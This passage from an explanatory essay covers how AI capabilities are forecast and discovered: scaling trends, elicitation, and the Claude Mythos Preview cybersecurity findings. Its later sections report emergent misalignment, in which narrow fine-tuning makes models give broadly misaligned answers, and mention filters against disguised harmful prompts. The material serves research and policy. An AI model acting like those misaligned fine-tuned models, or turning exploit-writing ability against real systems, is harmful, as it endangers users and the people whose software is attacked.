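- Breakthrough: scores stay low for a while and then climb, so the early part of the curve reveals little about the rest.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. The tasks included well-known benchmarks, so the irregular ones can't be dismissed as oddities.

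But the 39% applies to one set of experiments, and the same task can behave differently in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and a second group had both used, and three showed different trends in the two groups' data. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the Gadre group's data but followed a clean curve in the second group's, where the questions had more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's data, but only because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

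The result can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Pretraining losses can't be compared between models trained on different data, because they are averages over different text, so researchers measure both models on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against loss for models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. The RedPajama models looked better when they measured loss on C4, reaching good scores at a higher loss, but the C4 models looked better when they measured loss on text in 100 programming languages.

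The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the loss figures changed. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains more code, so a model trained on it can reach a given loss on code while its English is still fairly weak. A developer could justify choosing either dataset by changing the validation text.

### Better experiments with small models

Some of the unreliability may come from badly tuned small models, as Lourie, Cho and two researchers at Meta argue in a more hopeful paper, *Small-Scale Experiments*. The paper is about hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each training step moves the parameters.

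The researchers fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no trend. With 64 a trend appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models need the most careful tuning. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. Trying so many combinations is practical because models this small take little compute to train. The researchers calculated that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

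Even with careful tuning, small errors grow when a developer extends the curve a long way. The researchers fitted the law to several different samples of runs. The curves agreed closely over the sizes the researchers had tested but spread apart at larger sizes, because the estimate of the floor varied widely between samples. The largest test model was about eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit, but still tiny by current standards.

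Tuning also improves only the link between compute and loss. To get from loss to ability, the paper relies on the tendency of models with equal loss on the same data to have similar abilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that this held across changes in model size, hyperparameters, design and the way the text was split into tokens. Lourie, Cho and their co-authors checked it for two ways of arranging a network's layers. When they plotted accuracy on several easy tasks against loss, the results for both designs fell on the same line.

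Models with similar losses tend to have similar abilities, so a developer can improve a model without forecasting its abilities. If one design reaches every level of loss with less compute than another, it should also reach any ability with less compute, even if nobody knows at what loss the ability will appear. There are exceptions, however, since the 80 retrained Qwen models had similar losses but split into two groups on MMLU. The tendency also breaks down when the data changes, and changing the data is one of the main ways developers try to improve a model.

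### Using fine-tuning to find a jump early

None of these curves helps with an ability that every existing model lacks, because when all the scores are at the level of guessing, there is no slope to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got some information out of such models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. The fine-tuned models started to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in their prompts. Fine-tuning therefore lets weaker models show the ability, and fine-tuning on more examples lets even weaker ones show it.

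The method works in three steps. The researchers take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training and fine-tune each on different numbers of examples. They then describe each set of scores with a line that is flat until the loss falls to some value E and slopes upward from there:

score = A·max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the starting score and A is how steeply it rises. Finally, they fit the curve E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples, and extend it down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The value of E at that point is the predicted loss at which a model will start to show the ability without fine-tuning.

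Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks. They then removed the most advanced copies of the small model to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability was trained with 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

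That is a short range to forecast over, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge by comparing it with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast. But their task was harder, because OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems some of the time.

They also tried a more difficult programming test, APPS, on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost nothing. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept training larger models on the same data. Nobody could check this, because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. Even a small error in loss can matter in such a forecast, because the step from 70 to 325 billion parameters corresponds to a fall in loss of only about 0.15. An error of 0.1, which would have counted as a success in the earlier tests, would be a large miss in model size.

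Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, or it might bring out something the model could already do. They also expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents, because fine-tuning on one narrow task may not improve all the skills involved.

### How much post-training can add

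Most people use post-trained models, and post-training can raise a model's score substantially without any change in pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to forecast the best score a model can reach after post-training, given its pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 models with published scores and tested roughly 2,400 more.

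For each of six benchmarks, they drew a boundary that 98% of models with the same compute should not exceed. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the boundary is an S-shaped curve that starts low, climbs and levels off. They estimated, for example, that the best post-trained models with 10²⁴ operations of pretraining could reach 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

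They then divided the published models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary on one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

A boundary set far too high would also pass that check, since the share can't go above 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises a boundary for being too far above the scores. On that measure, the S-shaped curve had about a fifth less error than a single fixed limit that ignored compute. Knowing the compute helped, but much of the uncertainty remained.

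The boundary was least stable in mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding it. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated best score for models with 13 billion parameters on the hard mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, so a forecast based on size can quickly go out of date. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better methods, because the amount of training wasn't held fixed.

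Zhang and colleagues checked the boundary on later periods using only models within the range of compute covered by the fit. A developer can use the boundary to judge how good the next models in that range might be, but the check provides no evidence about much larger ones. The boundary also describes the best of many models, so any particular model could fall well below it.

### Early signs during a training run

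Once training has started, a developer can look inside the model for signs that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. The Pythia models used induction to complete the repeated digits. One of the attention heads involved focuses on the preceding token, and it usually forms before the ability appears.

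Howe trained 30 small two-layer networks on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. The ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe set an alarm to go off when attention to the preceding token passed a fixed level. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the networks gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (identical orders would give 1). The median alarm came 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run.

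A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. The two rules would have looked equally useful if judged by correlation alone.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not develop the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of these set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which the preceding token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not develop the ability. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required some improvement in copying.

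The length of the warning also depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the gap between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. The alarm's timing was steadier as a proportion of the time the ability took to appear, typically 84% across 80 runs. Howe turned this into a rule that predicts a range of times for the ability to appear, then tested it on five new networks with a learning rate not used before. In all five, the ability appeared within the predicted range.

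This forecasting was done carefully, with repeated tests on new networks, but it covers one simple ability in very small models. For the largest models, Howe notes that researchers don't know which internal change comes first for most abilities that developers worry about, and that a developer who trains a single model has no blocked copies on which to measure false alarms. The warning also comes too late to help developers decide whether to start training.

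### The record of forecasts about the whole field

People who don't train models have to forecast by extending the trend in published scores from one generation of models to the next. That trend reflects changes in method as well as scale. The forecasts of GPT-4's performance relied on the large model being trained in the same way as the small ones, but anyone predicting the best score two years from now has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet.

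Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that most, including Todd's own, had underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

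Todd gives two reasons for the errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Todd had also misjudged the shape of the curve. A rise from 2% to 4% looks small, but it is a doubling, and three more doublings at the same pace give 32%. Someone who expected another two points each time would have forecast 10%.

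Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey about that year's progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
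| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters came mostly from the audience of an AI newsletter, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, the leading AI companies earned about twice as much as the forecasters predicted.

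Their success on FrontierMath was also partly due to timing. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that people who answered the survey before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below o3's score.

Forecasters erred in the same direction in most of Todd's examples, which suggests that they misjudged the general pace of progress more than any one skill. There is some evidence that such a general pace exists. Zhang and colleagues found that three common factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores on their six benchmarks, and that only the first rose clearly with compute. A forecaster who predicts that factor accurately will be roughly right about many benchmarks.

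Participants in the 2025 survey forecast the general pace of progress fairly well, but their median forecast was still 20 points too low for cybersecurity and 7 points too high for software. Some of the cybersecurity error had little to do with what models could do. According to Epoch AI, several participants thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons during the year, which it did. Many had doubted that models would give meaningful help to people without expert training.

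Forecasts of single abilities are also hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten such predictions, in areas such as video games, logistics and mathematics. The forecaster gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, such as playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and a 20% chance of managing each of five harder tasks. If the 80% figures were right and the outcomes were independent, AI would manage all five easier tasks about a third of the time. The same result could also occur if the correct figure were 95%, and it takes many more predictions to tell which figure is right.

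Almost everyone underestimated how soon AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, described by Todd, the median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof that its AI had found. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. This was too low partly because FrontierMath scores rose faster than Todd expected. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and a perfect forecast of the FrontierMath score would not have corrected that error.

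## Why are some abilities found only after a model is finished?

Once a model exists, people can test it instead of forecasting, but somebody has to think of the right test. OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript. The company had already found other unexpected abilities while training the model, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (2023) quotes Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, as saying that developers learn of some abilities only after a model has a million users.

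### Inputs nobody has tried

The developer of a chess program knows what kind of task users can set it because it accepts only chess moves, but a language model accepts any text. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that made the game produce text on any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. Fine-tuning had changed what the model usually did without removing its other abilities.

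Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They don't think anyone should use a model for this, but they chose the task to show how a harmful ability can appear without anyone intending it. Their data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. It included whether each person reoffended and a risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from 137 facts about a defendant. The language models received only a short description of a defendant and a few worked examples. Larger models were more accurate, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

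The largest model also had a similar racial bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The model's ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included it. Even with race included, the model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS for both groups.

Both predictors are poor, so the experiment uncovered only a weak skill. But nobody had trained the models to judge defendants, and a developer who never asked them to would not have known about the ability or the bias.

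Sometimes researchers discover a better way to prompt a model on a familiar task. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Each new token the model produces depends on the earlier ones, so it can use the written steps to work out the answer. Researchers discovered this technique long after OpenAI had built GPT-3. On problems where it helps, anyone who had asked only for the final answer had underestimated what the model could do.

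Nolfi (2023) argues in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* that a model trained to predict human writing needs only the abilities of the people who wrote it, so it shouldn't develop any that are unknown to humans, though it could surpass people at familiar ones. Nolfi contrasts this with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and had no such limit. The argument applies less clearly to today's models, because developers now also train them by trial and error on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Even if the argument holds, nobody could test a model on everything people can do in writing.

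### What a failed test proves

If a model writes a working program, that shows it can write the program, unless it copied the answer from its training data. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon. Getting a model to show a capability is called elicitation, and a failure shows only that one attempt at it didn't succeed. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) therefore warn that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

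A model that fails a task once may solve it on another attempt. Let p be the chance that the model solves the task in one attempt, which is q(x) when the behaviour is success. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
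| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A tester who tries the first task once has a 98% chance of seeing the model fail, while a user who tries it 100 times will probably see it succeed at least once.

The formula applies to a single task, so an average score can't be used as p. If a model scores 2% on a benchmark because it always solves the same two problems out of a hundred, more attempts won't solve the other 98. Repeated attempts also help only people who can recognise a success. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked, but a patient who collects 100 different diagnoses can't tell which one is right.

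A long run of failures does put a statistical limit on p, but only for the prompt, tools and budget that the tester used.

### How much better elicitation adds

Much of the work of elicitation goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and feeds results back to it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with more. It also reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, spent two to three weeks of engineering time on scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. METR treats its measurements as lower bounds for this reason.

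More scaffolding isn't always better. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which adding long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points and adding tools by 3.3, but changing only the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) lowered it by 2.3. Another team scored about 74% on SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately minimal scaffold.

AI models can also do this work for other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI builders wrote scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. All 72 runs beat the small model's unaided score, and the average gain was nearly eight times the typical spread between repeated runs. Stronger target models had less to gain, and a scaffold could disrupt what they already did correctly. An evaluation of a small model can therefore go out of date when a better builder becomes available, even though the small model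 hasn't changed.

Testers can also let a model work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On the five main benchmarks, they allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it was told after each one whether that answer was correct.

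Larger budgets substantially improved results in mathematics, cybersecurity, general expert knowledge and command-line work. The newest models generally scored highest at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate new models more than old ones and make progress look slower than it is.

McFadyen and colleagues used simple, general methods, so even their results are lower bounds. However, the runs with feedback resemble the situation of a programmer who can test each attempt. They aren't a good guide to every use, because most people who ask a model a question have nobody to tell them when its answer is right.

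Strong models gain less from scaffolds than weaker models do, but more from extra time. One likely reason is that a scaffold mostly prevents avoidable mistakes, which strong models make less often, while extra time lets strong models attempt problems that weaker models could not solve however long they had.

Fine-tuning is harder to interpret than either, because it changes the model. Snell and colleagues could not tell whether it brought out an ability or helped create one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for separating the two. If a model succeeds after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs many thousands, its success is better evidence of what it can be trained to do than of what it could do before.

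### Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026 Anthropic discovered that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at hacking than its predecessors. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), signs during training had suggested only that the model would be very capable in general. The company reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours and then gave staff access to an early version on 24 February. Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to stress-test its models, tested what harm it could do and was staggered by its abilities, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

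Over the following weeks, Anthropic's testers used the model to find thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used only a simple scaffold and about a paragraph of instructions.

The biggest change was in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic had given the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

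One of Anthropic's internal tests showed a similar leap. It grades crashes in open-source software on five levels of severity, the highest of which is complete control over what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten targets. The public benchmarks Anthropic used showed a much smaller difference. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws from a description, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83. On Cybench, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic used, and did so in every trial, so that test could no longer measure improvement. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, a harder benchmark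 released soon afterwards, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws in the intended way, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

In Anthropic's Firefox tests, almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored higher than before, so the original test had understated its ability. After reading some transcripts, the testers suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised these two flaws as the most promising but could not exploit them, and did better when it had to explore the others.

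Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic made the model available to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before others had similar tools.

The source of the ability is disputed. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That is plausible, since understanding a flaw well enough to fix it also helps in exploiting it. The model also improved in many other areas. Progress on Anthropic's index of general ability was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the periods are divided, though the estimate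 for the new model is very uncertain.

The results are also consistent with Anthropic having trained the model directly on attacking software, although the company's statement contradicts this. Hacking suits training by trial and error, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Large jumps in one skill often come from training aimed at that skill, and Mythos Preview gained more in hacking than in most other areas. This explanation is a guess from the pattern of scores, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic keeps the details of its training private.

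If Anthropic's account is right, developers can't work out which dangerous abilities to test for from what they trained a model to do. But if Anthropic did train the model to hack, the company knew to test for hacking, and only the size of the gain could have surprised it.

The British government's AI Security Institute also found a large improvement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a tester who made only one attempt would have a 70% chance of not seeing the model complete it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and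 was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model's success therefore doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended system.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. The Institute noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A newer version later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the model had changed, this success doesn't prove that the earlier version could have done it with more effort.

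Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at tests of the early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the top of the older benchmarks.

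The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for a search on that scale. The startup AISLE says that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined.

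Part of the seemingly new ability may therefore have existed already, but nobody had spent enough money to elicit it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

### When fine-tuning changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave harmfully on tasks unrelated to the new training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that this could happen after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means that the bad behaviour spreads well beyond the subject of the training, and does not refer to model size.

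Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior substantially. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, on risky financial advice raised the share of its answers counted as misaligned from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The original model had produced no misaligned answers, so testing it would not have revealed that this could happen.

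Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that found it in models of several families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changed the model only very slightly. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that it is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the model.

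*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) presents evidence of a cause inside the model. As a network processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The researchers identified a pattern in these numbers that seemed to correspond to a kind of character, and blocked it throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same complexity left it at 27.5%. Adding the character pattern to the original model produced broad misalignment without fine-tuning.

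The result suggests that the fine-tuning drew on something the model already contained. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so the damage is partly foreseeable. Researchers still don't know why narrow training has such broad effects.

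A company that fine-tunes someone else's model should test it again, including on subjects the new training didn't cover. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recommends comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, and with a copy of the original fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind. Without the comparison to the original, a tester could blame fine-tuning for faults that were already there.

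### Open-ended testing as a requirement

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models should look for abilities they haven't anticipated. CSET explains that the European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance by other means, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

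The Code's main provision on this is Measure 3.2, which appears in Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign the Code agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", so a fixed list of questions would not be enough. Anthropic did something similar when it gave outside partners an early copy of Mythos Preview and let them decide how to test its hacking and AI research abilities. Measure 3.2 itself doesn't specify how long such testing should last or how a developer would know it had done enough.

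According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities, and must match the effort that people trying to misuse the model could make. Examples include more computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. This standard is hard to meet for a model that attackers can use for years, because the developer has to anticipate methods that may not exist when it runs the tests.

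Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, developers also monitor how the model behaves in use after release, for example by collecting users' reports and paying people who find faults. They must give enough independent testers free access to the model, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. When a model refuses dangerous requests, testers may not see whether it could carry them out, so they may learn more from a version that attempts them.

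Measure 4.1 of the Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for the possibility that the tests failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, and for improvements in those capabilities after the assessment. The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk, and sets no figure.

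## Why not work out behaviour from the network itself instead of testing inputs?

Open-ended testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, however long it lasts. But a developer also has the model's parameters and the program that uses them to compute an answer. Together these determine the probability of every possible response to every possible input. If the developer could work out the model's behaviour from them, it would be wrong to claim that behaviour can only be characterised by sampling.

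### Counting the inputs

Trying every input would also remove the need to generalise from a sample, but there are far too many to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, different prompts of 50 tokens (about 35 words). A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

Most of the 10²⁵⁰ prompts are gibberish, but too many would remain to test without them. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10⁵⁰ prompts, and the computer would have tested about one in 250 trillion of them. Current models also accept prompts much longer than 50 tokens.

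A proof can establish something about a huge number of cases without checking each one. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding every pair. A developer who could prove something similar about a model would not need to test it on every prompt.

### Expensive, but not undecidable

People sometimes argue that such proofs are impossible because the behaviour of computer programs is undecidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Later results extended this to almost any question about what a program does.

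Those results apply to programs with unlimited memory and time. A language model has a maximum input length and stores its numbers with limited precision, so it is a finite function. For each permitted input, the software performs a fixed number of operations and produces a list of probabilities for the next token. If the developer also caps the length of the answer, there are finitely many possible answers. Adding up the probabilities of those that show a behaviour gives q(x) exactly. An exhaustive search would therefore eventually answer a question such as "does any permitted prompt make the model print this password with a probability above 1%?"

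Working out behaviour from the network itself can take too long, and there may be no general way to speed it up. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that even for simple networks, checking whether any input in a given range leads to a given output is NP-complete. For every known general method of solving such problems, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Particular networks and questions can still be much easier.

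It is harder to work out the behaviour of an agent, which is a model that can use tools, for example to save notes, run programs and browse the web. If an agent's memory could grow without limit, the combined system could run any program, and Turing's result would apply to questions such as whether it will ever delete a certain file. Real agents have finite disks and usually a time limit, so strictly speaking they are finite too. They are still hard to analyse in practice because their inputs include web pages, emails and the output of other software. To prove what an agent will do, a developer would have to describe every input it might receive from the outside world.

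### What formal verification proves

In formal verification, researchers prove that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a stated range. The usual method is to work out how far each number inside the network can vary. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The result is then between 1.2 and 1.8, so it is positive for every permitted a and b, including combinations nobody has tested.

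The verifier repeats this calculation through the network, but it loses information as it does so. Suppose a later unit computes the difference between two numbers that are always equal. The difference is always zero, but a verifier that has recorded only that both numbers lie between 1.2 and 1.8 will calculate a range of −0.6 to 0.6. In a large network these errors build up until the ranges are too wide to prove the property, even when it is true.

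*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest between verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its input numbers and a condition on its output numbers. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier will give the same label however the pixels change within a small margin. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

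The largest network in the 2025 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of GPT-3. Some problems on this network allowed changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. Another set of problems used transformers, the type of network used in language models, but these had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the designers made them small enough to be worth attempting. A third set included networks of up to 68 million parameters, some of them transformers, but allowed only five input numbers to vary.

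Attention makes transformers difficult to verify. It turns a score for each token into a weight, and the weights must add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weight of all the others. Given only the range of each score, a verifier has to find the worst combination. The worst case has each score at the top or bottom of its range, but for 16 tokens that still leaves 65,536 combinations. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proved that checking 17 of them is enough.

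The tests used small networks with a single block of attention. For networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the new method raised the share of images with a proven label from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits and the same permitted change to the pixels, the share rose from 0.1% to only 1.2%. In a separate test on artificial data, neither the new method nor the older one proved anything with 32 or more tokens. A large language model has dozens of such blocks and may read many thousands of tokens.

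For large language models, researchers have turned to guarantees about parts outside the network, such as a filter that checks prompts. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi cite a method by Kumar and colleagues that deletes tokens from a prompt in many ways and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter recognises a harmful request, the method will also catch that request when a limited number of tokens are added to disguise it. The proof doesn't cover whether the filter recognises the original request, so developers have to measure that on a sample.

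Other tools enforce rules while an agent is running, for example by blocking certain actions. A developer can be confident that an agent with no access to email won't send any, even on untested inputs, without knowing anything about its parameters. That certainty comes from the restrictions around the model, so it doesn't help when a system's job is to write emails and the worry is what they will say.

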